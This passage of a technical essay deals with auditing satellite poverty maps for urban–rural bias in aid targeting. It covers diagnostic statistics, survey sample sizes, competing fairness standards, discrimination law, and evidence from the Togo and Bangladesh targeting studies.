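Koebe and colleagues also object to percentage errors for very small populations. Only about 13 people lived at another German site, so a grid that put 7 there would have a large percentage error. This is a good objection to the figures for individual countries, since Germany's is based on three dams and about 100 people. It barely applies to the overall bias, which is calculated by adding up people across sites before dividing, so tiny sites have almost no weight.

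A more serious problem is that China accounts for 203 of the 307 areas in the sample. Without them, the combined result is similar, but the ranking of the datasets changes completely. WorldPop's bias worsens from −53 to −71 per cent, while the bias of another dataset, GRUMP, improves from −67 to −12 per cent. A programme therefore shouldn't choose a dataset by its overall ranking, even though Láng-Ritter and colleagues recommend WorldPop for large-scale work.

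In a preprint titled *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who produce the grids, attribute the errors at dam sites to models that treat lakes and reservoirs as permanent. If the water map used to build a grid already includes a new reservoir, the grid will show nobody living there, even for a year when people still lived in the valley. The grids would then be bound to fail at dam sites, and their errors there would be a poor guide to their accuracy in ordinary villages. Uhl and colleagues estimate that such misplacement affects less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population.

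According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences between datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. WorldPop has an obvious interest in this result, but its argument about water is specific and easy to check. The original researchers have since moved closer to WorldPop's position. In a note added to Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, they accept that people a grid misplaces may still be in the overall count.

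The dispute is mostly about whether people are missing from the totals, but counting people in the wrong place can also do harm when aid is shared out. Koebe and colleagues write that grids typically assign the inhabitants of small rural settlements to the nearest larger one. Suppose a village has 1,000 people and a nearby town has 5,000, and a grid moves 400 villagers into the town. The district total of 6,000 is still correct, so a programme that pays districts by population makes no error, but one that pays each settlement by population gives the village 40 per cent too little and the town 8 per cent too much.

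In most of the ten countries, this would add to an existing shortfall for villages. In the Philippines or the United States, it could partly offset an excess for rural areas, so their overall share of the money could look right even though individual villages still got too little. A programme that allocates money to areas smaller than a district should therefore check the grid against a recent local count in some small villages, away from new reservoirs, before using it to set payments.

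## Detecting reliance from the predictions alone

The checks so far need surveyed wealth for a good number of places, and many programmes don't have it. They usually have the predictions and an urban or rural label for every place. A programme can use these alone to measure how closely predicted wealth follows urbanisation. This measurement doesn't show whether towns or villages will get too much aid, but a published figure from a past survey is often enough to settle that.

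### Five statistics to compute

1. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted wealth and an urban score, such as the built-up share of each place or a model's estimate of the chance that it is urban. If there is only a label, use 1 for urban and 0 for rural.
2. Calculate the between-group share of the predicted variance, p(1 − p)d² / (p(1 − p)d² + s²). Here p is the rural share of places and d is the gap between the average urban and the average rural prediction. The variance within groups, s², is an average over both groups, weighted by their numbers of places.
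3. Divide d by s to get the standardised gap of the predictions.
4. Count the urban places among those with the lowest predictions, down to the number of places the programme can afford.
5. Calculate the spread of the predictions separately for urban and rural places.

The table shows the results of these steps for models P and Q from the made-up country of 640 villages and 360 towns, with money for 200 places. The last column gives the same statistics for true wealth, which the auditor doesn't know.

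| | Model P | Model Q | True wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the urban label | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Between-group share | 61% | 19% | 28% |
| Standardised gap | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.29 |
| Towns among the lowest 200 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Spread within each group | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Model P clearly relies on urbanisation. The difference between towns and villages accounts for three fifths of the variation in its predictions, and no town is below the cut-off. Its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.78 with the urban label, close to the maximum of 0.83. The maximum for a yes-or-no label is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the urban share. Model Q's figures would not worry an auditor who saw them alone.

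For a given rural share, the second and third statistics contain the same information. The between-group share is easier to explain to a programme's staff, while the standardised gap is better for comparing countries because it doesn't depend on how many of the places are towns.

When developers publish only ranks, an auditor can compare every town with every village and find A, the share of pairs in which the town has the higher prediction. If the predictions in each group would follow bell curves of equal width on some scale, the standardised gap on that scale is √2 · Φ⁻¹(A), where Φ⁻¹(A) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share A of a bell curve lies. A is 97 per cent for model P and 76 per cent for model Q.

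If the developer hasn't published the map, an auditor can ask for predictions for a chosen set of places. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies audits like this, where the auditor has a pool of unlabelled cases and sends queries to the model's owner. Its measure of disparity keeps the sign, which some earlier audits dropped, because the sign identifies the favoured group. The sign matters here too, because a difference of 0.3 between two standardised gaps means little until we know which gap is larger.

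### Two countries with the same map

No calculation with the predictions and labels can establish that an allocation is unfair. To prove this, write ŷ_i for the prediction for place i, m for the average prediction, and m_g for the average in the place's own group. Now imagine two countries with these true wealth values:

Country A: y_i = ŷ_i
Country B: y_i = ŷ_i − m_g + m

In country A, wealth follows urbanisation as closely as the predictions do, and the map is perfect. In country B, towns and villages are equally wealthy on average, so the whole gap the map shows between them is false. The predictions and labels are the same in both countries, so any statistic calculated from them is the same too.

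In country A, the 200 poorest places are all villages, so a programme that uses model P's predictions makes no error. In country B, the 200 poorest are 128 villages and 72 towns, so the same programme gives villages a share of the allocation that is 36 percentage points too high. A between-group share of 61 per cent is therefore evidence that the model relies on urbanisation, but that reliance could be entirely justified.

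Even if you know the map's R², you can't tell from its predictions whether villages get too little or too much. Model Q has an R² of 0.60 in the made-up country, where it gives villages 4 points too little. The same predictions would also have an R² of 0.60 in a country where towns are only 0.70 richer than villages and the spread within each group is 0.94. The 200 poorest places there would be 169 villages and 31 towns, and model Q would give villages about 5 points too much. Both countries have the same total variance, and in both the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, as they should be in a well-fitted model.

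To verify the definitions of fairness in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), an auditor needs the joint distribution of the prediction, the group and the true outcome, but here the auditor has only the first two. Statistical parity, one of the measures in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), requires only that both groups be selected at the same rate, so anyone can check it from the decisions alone. But there is no reason for a programme for the poorest places to select towns and villages at the same rate if their poverty rates differ.

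### Using one published figure

With the standardised gap in true wealth, an auditor can also tell whether a model will give villages too much aid or too little. The auditor can calculate this gap from a survey report that gives the average wealth of urban and rural places and the spread within each group, or from the correlation between wealth and the urban label. In the made-up country, the true gap of 1.29 is enough to show that villages will get too much aid with model P and too little with model Q.

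If the survey gives the urban share of the poorest fifth of places, the test is even simpler and needs no assumption about bell curves or equal spreads. In the example, that share is 6 per cent in the survey, 0 per cent in model P's predictions and 10 per cent in model Q's.

Neither version requires matching a prediction to the true wealth of the same place. The allocation gap depends only on how many towns are predicted to be below the cut-off and how many truly are, and these counts can come from separate sources. Recall does require matching. Model P selects 200 villages, and 188 of the 200 poorest places are villages. The two lists could share anywhere from none to all of those 188, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 0 to 94 per cent, and it is actually about 51 per cent.

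Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, study how far separate sources can narrow such a range. Their example is a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while census tables link occupation to ethnicity. They generate joint distributions that agree with both sources and calculate the fairness measure for each. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the resulting range always contained the true value. The middle of the range was much less reliable as an estimate. For the difference in approval rates, its errors averaged close to zero but were typically around 15 percentage points in individual cases, far larger than most of the allocation gaps in the ten countries.

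The published spread has to be the spread among places, because the predictions are for places. Survey reports often give the spread among households, which is larger. Suppose the spread among households within each group is 1.20 and half of that variance lies between places, so that the spread among places is about 0.85. Dividing the gap of 1.10 by 1.20 gives 0.92, when the correct figure is 1.10 divided by 0.85, or 1.29. Model Q's gap of 1.0 would then look too large, and the auditor would conclude that villages get too much aid when they get too little. Sampling error in the survey has a similar but smaller effect, because it also widens the measured spread.

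An old survey, or one from a neighbouring region, may give the wrong figure for the area where the programme works. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses unlabelled data to estimate how common an outcome is within each group after conditions have changed. The estimate requires an assumption, which for towns would be that poor towns look the same to the model in both areas, and so do other towns. Suppose that in the surveyed area the map put 60 per cent of poor towns and 2 per cent of other towns below a line. In the new area it puts 5 per cent of all towns there. If π is the share of towns that are poor,

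0.60π + 0.02(1 − π) = 0.05

which gives a π of about 5 per cent. For model P the method fails, because it puts practically no town below the line, whether the town is poor or not. So the estimate is least available where the map relies most on urbanisation.

### Bias amplification and stereotyping

Researchers who study image classifiers have a measure that works much like this comparison with a published figure. Bias amplification is the extent to which a model's predictions exaggerate a link between group and outcome that already exists in the data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, measure it by comparing how often each group gets a label in the predictions and in the truth. With villages and towns as the groups and "among the poorest 200" as the label, their formula becomes

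½ [(villages selected − villages poor) / all villages + (towns poor − towns selected) / all towns]

Model P scores ½ (12/640 + 12/360), or +0.026, and model Q scores −0.017. Because the number of places is fixed, villages can gain places only if towns lose them, so where villages are the poorer group the measure always has the same sign as their allocation gap. The measure expresses the same error as the gap in different units, and calculating it requires the same published figure.

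Wang and Russakovsky examine an older measure that takes the true rates from the training data, so it needs no ground truth for the test cases. This works only if the training and test data come from the same population, and the same condition applies to using a past survey. They warn that amplification measures treat the correlations in the data as correct, and that other measures are better suited to the fair allocation of resources. In a poverty audit, this warning matters most if the wealth index itself favours towns.

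*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A model can reasonably predict that women wear earrings more often than men, but if it exaggerates the difference, it may be using gender as a proxy. The paper leaves out combinations that are very rare in the test data, for example those that occur fewer than ten times. By that rule, the made-up country's 12 poor towns would barely be enough to audit the whole country, and a test set with a quarter of the places would have only about three of them.

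In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out when amplification occurs. In one, they made each training image by blending two photographs, one that determined the group and one that determined the class the model had to predict. They varied how visible each photograph was. The model's predictions understated the link between group and class when the class was easier to see, and exaggerated it when the group was clearly easier to see.

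The ten-country results fit this pattern loosely. The Philippine and American maps have the lowest R² of the ten, yet their images distinguish towns from villages in 90 and 99 per cent of pairs, and these are the two countries where villages got too much aid. But two countries out of ten could easily fit by chance, and Hall and colleagues studied only classification into two classes. They also found more amplification in models with too few parameters or very strong penalties on their weights, which suggests that the penalty in a ridge regression is worth checking.

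Stereotyping is closer to what happens inside model P. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, describe it as pulling every member p of a group towards a single example c:

p_α = (1 − α)p + αc

When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α is 1, all members of the group become identical. If c is the group's average, the average stays the same and the spread is multiplied by 1 − α. Model P keeps the full gap but has half the spread, which corresponds to an α of 0.5. If c were a prosperous city centre, the average for towns would also rise and the gap would widen.

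An auditor can't recover α from the predictions alone. Abbasi and colleagues get around this by assuming that both groups would look essentially the same in an undistorted world. That assumption makes little sense for towns and villages, which usually differ in wealth, but an auditor can use a published figure for the true spread instead. α is then 1 minus the ratio of the predicted spread to the true spread. The formula also leaves the order of places within a group unchanged. Model P changes that order too, so α describes its loss of spread but not how badly it ranks villages.

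### How many places to survey

If no suitable published figure exists, or if the decision is important enough to need confirmation, the programme can measure wealth in separate random samples of towns and villages. The predictions cover every place, so their standardised gap has no sampling error, but the estimate of the true gap does.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. Under their method, an auditor certifying a violation needs strong protection against false accusations, so they declare one only if the lower end of the disparity's confidence interval is above the tolerance. An auditor screening for early warnings accepts more false alarms to miss fewer problems.

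For certification, the logic of their test gives a sample size. With n towns and n villages, the variance of the estimated standardised gap is roughly (2 + D²/4) / n, where D is the true gap. If Δ is the distance between the predicted and true gaps and δ is the tolerance, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² (2 + D²/4) / (Δ − δ)²

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false accusation to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real violation. The formula assumes normal distributions and that the country has far more places than the sample includes.

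For model P, Δ is 1.29. The formula gives a sample of 9 towns and 9 villages with no tolerance, and 11 of each with a tolerance of 0.1, which corresponds to roughly one percentage point of aid in the example. The formula is unreliable for such small samples, so 30 of each would be a sensible minimum. For model Q, Δ is only 0.29, so the sample rises to about 173 of each without the tolerance and about 400 with it. A small audit can therefore detect extreme reliance on urbanisation, but detecting an error like model Q's requires a large survey.

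Checking whether wealth varies more among towns than among villages takes a moderate sample. The programme needs about 75 towns and 75 villages to distinguish a spread of 1.00 from one of 0.75 with the same error rates.

If a map selects no towns at all, a cheaper screening test is to survey a random sample of towns and look for any that are among the poorest fifth. If one town in 30 truly is, as in the example, a sample of 70 has a nine in ten chance of including at least one. Finding one proves that the map has missed a poor town, but not that towns lose much aid overall. The interviewers should visit enough households to be sure that the town is really below the cut-off.

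Predictions can make a labelled sample go further. Pettersson and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average as

average prediction over all unlabelled places − average of (prediction − truth) over surveyed places

An auditor can apply this method to towns and villages separately and subtract one result from the other. The uncertainty then comes from the map's errors instead of from variation in wealth. Within each group, model Q's errors have about half the variance of true wealth, so the required sample falls from 173 to about 100 each of towns and villages. Model P's errors have three quarters of the variance of true wealth, so the sample shrinks less.

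Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, report a gain of similar size in two medical audits. Their method fills in missing outcomes with a regression fitted to each group's labelled cases, and it cut the variance of the results by about 50 per cent compared with using the labelled cases alone. It remains valid even if the regression has the wrong form, as long as the regression includes the model's score and its decision. They warn that an earlier method, which depends on a particular form being right, can give very precise but biased answers.

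Other ways of reducing the number of labels needed are riskier for poverty maps. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the scores of several classifiers. The method uses clusters in the scores to infer the true classes, and it reduced the error in estimated performance by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled cases alone. Several competing poverty maps could serve as the classifiers. But if they all rely on urbanisation, the clearest clusters in their predictions may separate towns from villages rather than poor places from others, and a few dozen labels might not correct the mistake.

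The sample must also include places that the map classifies as not poor. Under model P, a programme that collects data only where it pays would never measure a town. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions where the true outcome is observed only for accepted cases and a model predicts the rest, and it analyses how errors in those predictions distort the measured disparity. Using the map under audit to fill in the unsurveyed towns would be worse still, because it would repeat the map's prediction that none of them is poor.

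### Evidence for the first statistic

Aiken and colleagues tested the rank correlation between predicted wealth and an urban score that they had predicted from the same satellite images. They calculated this correlation in each of their 100 random splits of a country's places, then correlated it with the allocation gap for villages. The result should be positive if reliance on urbanisation gives villages too much aid. They did the same for the loss of spread, which is the difference between the standard deviations of true and predicted wealth. That result should be negative, because they expect shrinkage to take aid from villages.

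| Country | Urban score, poorest fifth | Urban score, all budgets | Loss of spread, poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| Philippines | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| India | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Mexico | 0.11 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Colombia | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Peru | 0.04 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Kenya | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.31 |
| Indonesia | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Honduras | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
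| Nigeria | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Only the American correlation for the urban score is large. The score accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the allocation gap from split to split there (the square of the correlation), against 4 per cent in the Philippines and little more than 1 per cent elsewhere. Even if there were no relationship, 100 independent splits would still give correlations as far as 0.2 from zero, so the other nine results at the poorest fifth are compatible with chance.

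The splits are also less informative than 100 separate surveys would be. Any two share about a quarter of their test places and three quarters of their training places. Adding more splits wouldn't solve this, because they would all come from the same survey.

Another limitation is that the test compares versions of the same map that differ only in which places fell into the training set. An auditor wants to know whether a map with a high value is likely to be unfair, which would require comparing different maps or countries. The weak correlations therefore don't show that the statistic is useless to an auditor, but they provide little evidence in its favour. It did perform best in the two countries where villages got too much.

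The correlations with the loss of spread are all negative in the ten cases when the budget covers the poorest fifth, which would be unlikely by chance, but only Kenya's is larger than 0.2 in magnitude. Averaged over all budgets, eight of the ten are negative. Calculating the loss of spread also requires the true spread, so it can't be done from the predictions alone.

Even when the true spread is known, the total loss can mislead because it combines the gap between groups with the spread within them. Total spread in the made-up country is 1.00 for true wealth, 0.78 for model Q and 0.68 for model P. Model P loses more spread but gives villages too much, while model Q gives them too little. Calculating the gap and the within-group spreads separately avoids this problem. However, the case for the standardised gap is based on arithmetic, and Aiken and colleagues didn't test it against their allocation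 gaps. Counting towns at the cut-off is also useful because a few unusual towns probably decide the result in countries like Peru.

### False alarms and misses

An urban score from the same images can make reliance look stronger than it is. If new metal roofs make a village look richer and more urban than it is, they raise both its predicted wealth and its urban score. Wang and Russakovsky found a related problem in a model that recognised objects and people's gender in photographs. Among training images with a keyboard, 70 per cent showed men, but the figure in the predictions was 83 per cent. The excess came from labelling too many people near keyboards as men. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, although the higher figure made it look as though it was using men as a cue for keyboards. An auditor should therefore repeat the first step with official labels or a score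 from a separate source.

A high correlation between predicted wealth and the urban score can be correct, because more built-up places may really be richer, even among places with the same label. Aiken and colleagues' rank correlations between true wealth and the urban score provide a benchmark, since a perfect wealth map would match them. They are 0.24 in the United States, 0.63 in the Philippines and 0.75 in Honduras. A map with a correlation of 0.7 would therefore be alarming in the United States but normal in Honduras.

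Coarse or inaccurate labels mostly cause misses. Suppose the official list in the made-up country mislabels 36 towns as villages and 36 villages as towns. Model P's standardised gap falls from 2.6 to 1.8, model Q's from 1.0 to 0.8, and the true gap from 1.29 to 1.04. The comparison still shows the direction of both models' errors correctly, as long as the predictions and the published figure use the same labels. An auditor who calculated model Q's gap with accurate labels but took the true gap from a survey with inaccurate ones would compare 1.00 with 1.04 and see almost no error.

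The steps that use labels also can't detect reliance on urbanisation within a group. A map that predicted only the built-up share of each place could have about the right standardised gap, the right number of towns below the cut-off and a plausible spread, and so pass all of those steps. The first step would detect the problem, because the map's rank correlation with built-up share would be 1. Calculating that correlation separately for towns and villages helps, especially for a programme that covers only one group.

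Finally, a map that selects no towns may be reproducing its target accurately. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues used a target that labels no urban division as poor, so a perfect map of it would select none. Urban values of their asset index also covered a limited range, which they think may be one reason their model ranked urban divisions less well than rural ones (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76, respectively). A narrow spread of urban predictions could therefore result from the model, the index or the towns themselves.

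## Deciding whether the difference is unfair

Whether an allocation gap is unfair depends on what the programme owes each group, and reasonable standards can disagree about the same map.

### Four standards

In the made-up country of 640 villages and 360 towns, the 200 poorest places are 188 villages and 12 towns. Model P, which relies heavily on urbanisation, selects 200 villages and no towns. For villages and towns separately, let S be the number of places selected, T the number among the poorest 200, and H the number that are both.

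- Matching shares: S equals T in each group, so the allocation gap is zero.
- Equal recall: H / T is the same for towns and villages.
- Equal average error: predicted wealth minus true wealth has the same average in both groups.
- No loss: H / T in each group is at least as high as under the method the map replaces.

The table applies these standards to model P and to model Q, which selects 180 villages and 20 towns. It assumes that the old method was a lottery that gave each of the 1,000 places a 20 per cent chance of selection.

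| Standard | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matching shares | Fails: towns get 0% of the aid, not 6% | Fails: towns get 10%, not 6% |
| Equal recall | Fails: 54% of poor villages, 0% of poor towns | Fails: 62% of poor villages, 50% of poor towns |
| Equal average error | Passes: zero in both groups | Fails: villages 0.14 too high, towns 0.26 too low |
| No loss | Fails: poor towns' chance falls from 20% to 0% | Passes: both groups do better |

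Average error is an unreliable guide here. Model P passes because it overestimates the wealth of poor towns and underestimates that of rich ones, and the errors cancel out. Its predictions for the 12 poor towns are too high by 1.4 on average, which is more than the standard deviation of wealth across the country. Model P would fail if we measured the error in ranks, because on average it ranks towns about 94 places too rich and villages about 53 places too poor.

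Whether a model meets the no-loss standard depends on the method it replaces. If the programme had previously drawn villages by lot and ignored towns, model P would pass, because poor villages' chance of selection would rise from 31 to 54 per cent and poor towns would still have none. Almost any map would pass if the old method were bad enough. The standard also has to apply to groups rather than to individual villages, because some poor villages would lose the chance that the lottery gave them.

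*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also starts from the principle "first do no harm", but it compares the possible allocations with one another. It considers only those on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, and picks the fairest. If we judge each group's outcome by recall, this method rules out model P whenever model Q is available, because Q finds more of the poor villages and more of the poor towns.

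Limiting the total number of mistakes doesn't guarantee fairness between groups. Pettersson and colleagues developed a method that lets a programme cap the share of eligible neighbourhoods it leaves out. The 12 poor towns are 6 per cent of the poorest places, so a programme could leave out all 12 and stay within a 6 per cent cap.

The table counts places, but Algama and colleagues point out that an aid programme also has to consider population. If each town had 5,000 people and each village 1,000, the 12 poor towns would hold 24 per cent of the people in the poorest places. All four standards also assume that the ground truth doesn't itself favour towns.

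### Why equal recall conflicts with a single cut-off

Equal recall is an intuitive standard because it gives a poor place the same chance of aid whether it is a town or a village. However, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* explains that even a method that treats towns and villages identically will usually fail this standard if one group is poorer.

Suppose interviewers measured wealth in every place, with random errors half as large as the spread of wealth within each group, and the programme selected the 200 places with the lowest measured wealth. It would include about 77 per cent of the poor villages but 68 per cent of the poor towns. Poor towns are on average 0.33 below the cut-off and poor villages 0.53 below it, so a small error is more likely to exclude a poor town.

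To equalise recall, the programme must use a more generous cut-off for towns. With model P's rankings within each group, it would need to select about 41 towns and 159 villages to find 46 per cent of the poor places in each group. Only five or six of those towns would truly be among the poorest 200. The programme would reach 92 poor places instead of 102, and towns would get about 20 per cent of the aid instead of the correct 6 per cent. By the model's estimate, the last town selected would be about 0.9 richer than the first village left out.

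*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) finds a similar conflict in diabetes screening, where the aim is to screen each racial group at the same rate. If doctors screen everyone with an estimated risk above 1.5 per cent, they screen 76 per cent of White patients and 93 per cent of Asian patients. Equal rates would require a lower cut-off for White patients and a higher one for Asian patients. Some White patients would then get a test they don't need, while some Asian patients at higher risk would go without one. The paper concludes that this harms members of every group.

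Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, discusses how mathematical definitions of fairness generally cannot all be met at once, and argues for a shift from formal to substantive fairness. For an aid programme, that could mean asking what happens to a poor town that gets nothing, and whether another programme would help it.

If the aim is to reach the poorest places, matching shares is a better test than equal recall, though the programme should still report recall for each group. A moderate difference in recall may come only from the groups' different poverty rates. A recall of zero is much more serious because even the poorest town then has practically no chance of aid.

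### Why correct shares may still be unfair

Stretching model P's predictions within each group, as described earlier, gives villages and towns their correct shares of 188 and 12 places. But when a village and a town are equally poor, both 0.43 below the true cut-off, the village has a 49 per cent chance of selection and the town only 22 per cent, because the model pulls the town's prediction towards the urban average.

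The town could complain that an equally poor village had a better chance. It could also complain that it was poor enough to qualify and got nothing, regardless of how villages fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds of complaint, comparative and non-comparative, and notes that people disagree about whether the second kind is really about fairness. Matching shares resolves neither complaint, because it concerns only each group's total.

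The errors can also fall on groups that the programme never considered. In their ten-country study, Aiken and colleagues note that urbanisation correlates with race, age and religion, and they compare relying on it to stereotyping. Suppose an ethnic minority lives in 9 of the 12 poor towns and 10 of the 188 poor villages. Even if the programme set the correct shares for towns and villages, it would find about 37 per cent of the minority's poor places and 51 per cent of the other poor places, although the model has no data on ethnicity.

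A lottery also misses many poor places, but different ones each time, whereas a map will probably miss the same poor town in every round and in every other programme that uses the map. An essay in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that this kind of harm, in which decisions sustain patterns that undermine equal status and opportunity, should be a central concern. It is more doubtful about the idea that a decision wrongs someone by compounding an injustice they have already suffered.

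### Indirect discrimination

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is unlawful indirect discrimination if it particularly disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Place of residence isn't a protected characteristic under the Act or under many other countries' laws. Under a law like this, people in an overlooked town would have to show that the map disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic group, which requires data on where its members live. The government could reply that reaching the poorest places is a legitimate aim and that it couldn't afford a better method.

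Place can still matter where it is closely tied to race. In *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that a council had indirectly discriminated by race when it treated a formerly White area differently from two Black townships, although the court found only part of that treatment unfair. The United Nations committee that oversees the treaty on economic and social rights goes further, saying in its General Comment 20 (2009) that people's enjoyment of those rights should not depend on whether they live in an urban or rural area.

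### The case for using proxies

The main argument for proxies is that measuring poverty directly costs too much. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detailed consumption survey in Bangladesh cost about $10 per household, and cites costs of $50 to $500 elsewhere. The programme in the paper had about $5 million and 100,000 households to screen. Interviewing all of them at $50 each would have used the whole budget.

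The usual alternative is a proxy means test, based on facts such as housing and family size. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests. These tests also judge households partly by their group. In the Bangladeshi test, 5 of the 20 most heavily weighted variables identified the area where the household lived.

Programmes that don't use satellite maps miss many people too. *Improving Access to Cash Transfers in Brazil, Colombia, and Mexico* (2026), a brief from the American Institutes for Research, reports that national cash transfer programmes leave out 69 per cent of eligible people in Colombia, 75 per cent in Mexico and about 28 per cent in Brazil. These figures reflect failures in running the programmes as well as in identifying the poor, so they aren't directly comparable with a map's recall.

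A programme could avoid proxies by paying everyone or surveying everyone. Pettersson and colleagues simulated both options in 17 African countries, along with a method that used predictions where they were clear and surveys elsewhere. The combined method delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than either alternative.

This is a strong argument for using some proxy, but not for using any particular one. Residents of a poor town that a map misses have a stronger complaint if the programme could have afforded a method that would probably have identified the town as poor.

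### Results from Togo and Bangladesh

Two studies compare targeting methods on the same households or people. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, cites a clear gain from machine learning in Togo, where a model based on phone records identified 47 per cent of the poor, compared with 33 per cent for geographic targeting. In Bangladesh, targeting with phone records identified 32 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a proxy means test. The original papers confirm these figures but include other comparisons that affect how to interpret them.

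The table shows what share of the poor each method identified. "The poor" means the poorest 29 per cent of the people or households surveyed in Togo and the poorest 21 per cent of households in Bangladesh, which are the shares the programmes had enough money to cover.

| Method | Togo, 100 poorest cantons | Togo, whole country | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Poorest small areas | 33% | 48% | 24% |
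| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 39% | 45% | – |
| Phone records | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Community ranking | – | – | 26% |
| Proxy means test | – | 63% | 52% |

The figure of 33 per cent comes from choosing cantons with a satellite-based wealth map. Among cantons that were already the poorest in the country, the map did little better than random choice. Choosing whole prefectures found 39 per cent, so the phone model's advantage over the best geographic method was 8 percentage points, not 14. This comparison probably favours the prefecture method, because the proxy means test used as ground truth for the rural programme included the prefecture.

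Across the whole country, with poverty measured by consumption, the phone model identified 50 per cent of the poor and the canton map identified 48 per cent. Location is much more informative when a programme has to choose between rich and poor regions than when every candidate region is poor. The Bangladeshi study covered only three neighbouring sub-districts, and its geographic index, based on night lights, built-up area and other data, also did little better than chance.

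The phone model depends heavily on location too. In the Togo study, Aiken and colleagues tested a version that used only the locations of people's calls. For the rural programme, its predictions correlated at 0.35 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.41 for the full model. A model that scores each person separately can therefore still base those scores largely on where people live.

They also compared the share of each group that a method selected with the share that was truly poor, which is a version of matching shares. They did this for gender, ethnicity, religion, age and several other characteristics. No method matched the shares perfectly, but geographic targeting produced the largest differences. This supports the concern that judging people by place also affects groups the programme didn't intend to treat differently.

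Whether a more accurate method is worth its cost depends on the budget. The Bangladeshi study measured benefit with a formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with half the consumption. Screening with the proxy means test cost about $178,000, against $47,000 for phone records, and would have reduced each payment from $236 to $229. But it would have achieved 58.5 per cent of the benefit of perfect targeting, against 45.1 per cent for phone records. Using phone records to save money would therefore be hard to defend in that programme.

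The result was narrowly reversed in Togo, where phone records would have achieved 68.1 per cent of the possible benefit and the proxy means test 65.7 per cent. The budget was about the same, but Togo had twice as many households to screen. The calculation assumes a survey cost of $1.25 per household, and the phone method's lead would be larger at $4, the median in earlier research. Togo also had no national register of households in 2020, so a proxy means test wasn't an option when the programme expanded.

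Kasy (2024) similarly argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* for judging automated decisions by their effect on people's welfare, but considers that effect both across and within groups. Total welfare isn't a sufficient measure, because it could rise while poor towns still get nothing.

### People who are missing from the data

Both studies' results also depend on how they treat people without phones. In Togo, the 47 per cent applies only to mobile subscribers. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 77 per cent of rural households had a phone. If the rate was the same among poor households, the programme could have found at most about 36 per cent of all the poor.

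Geographic targeting would not have helped people without phones, because Novissi paid by mobile money. Its recall would fall in the same proportion, from 33 to about 25 per cent. The phone model also excluded some people whom geographic targeting would not have, because it could score only those who had recently used their SIM card. About 27 per cent of the SIM cards used to register had made no calls or sent no texts in the months the model used.

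These exclusions affect women and poorer households more. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of women. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that their model wrongly excluded women more often than men, but their test included only households with a phone number that matched the records.

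In Bangladesh, only 4 per cent of households had no phone, and they were not poorer on average than the others. The researchers ranked households without usable phone data last for aid, so the 32 per cent already counts them as missed, which is the better way to report recall.

Pritadrajati warns that average accuracy can rise while a programme keeps missing the same households. This problem can be harder to notice with satellite maps than with phone records, because the maps give a prediction for every place that has an image. If interviewers never list the households in a new informal settlement, those households will be missing from the survey data used to check the map, and the map could meet all four standards while the settlement gets nothing. Before applying the standards, a programme should compare its list of places with recent local knowledge. At this stage, it should also count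 eligible people who can't register or receive a payment as missed.

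## Correcting the predictions or the allocation

A programme that finds an unfair allocation gap can adjust the map's predictions, change how it uses them to select places, retrain the model or collect new data. The easiest remedies need only the existing predictions and some old survey data, but they often do not change who gets aid.

### What can change a ranking

A programme that funds a fixed number of places uses only the order of the predictions. Correcting every prediction with the same increasing function keeps that order, so the programme funds the same places.

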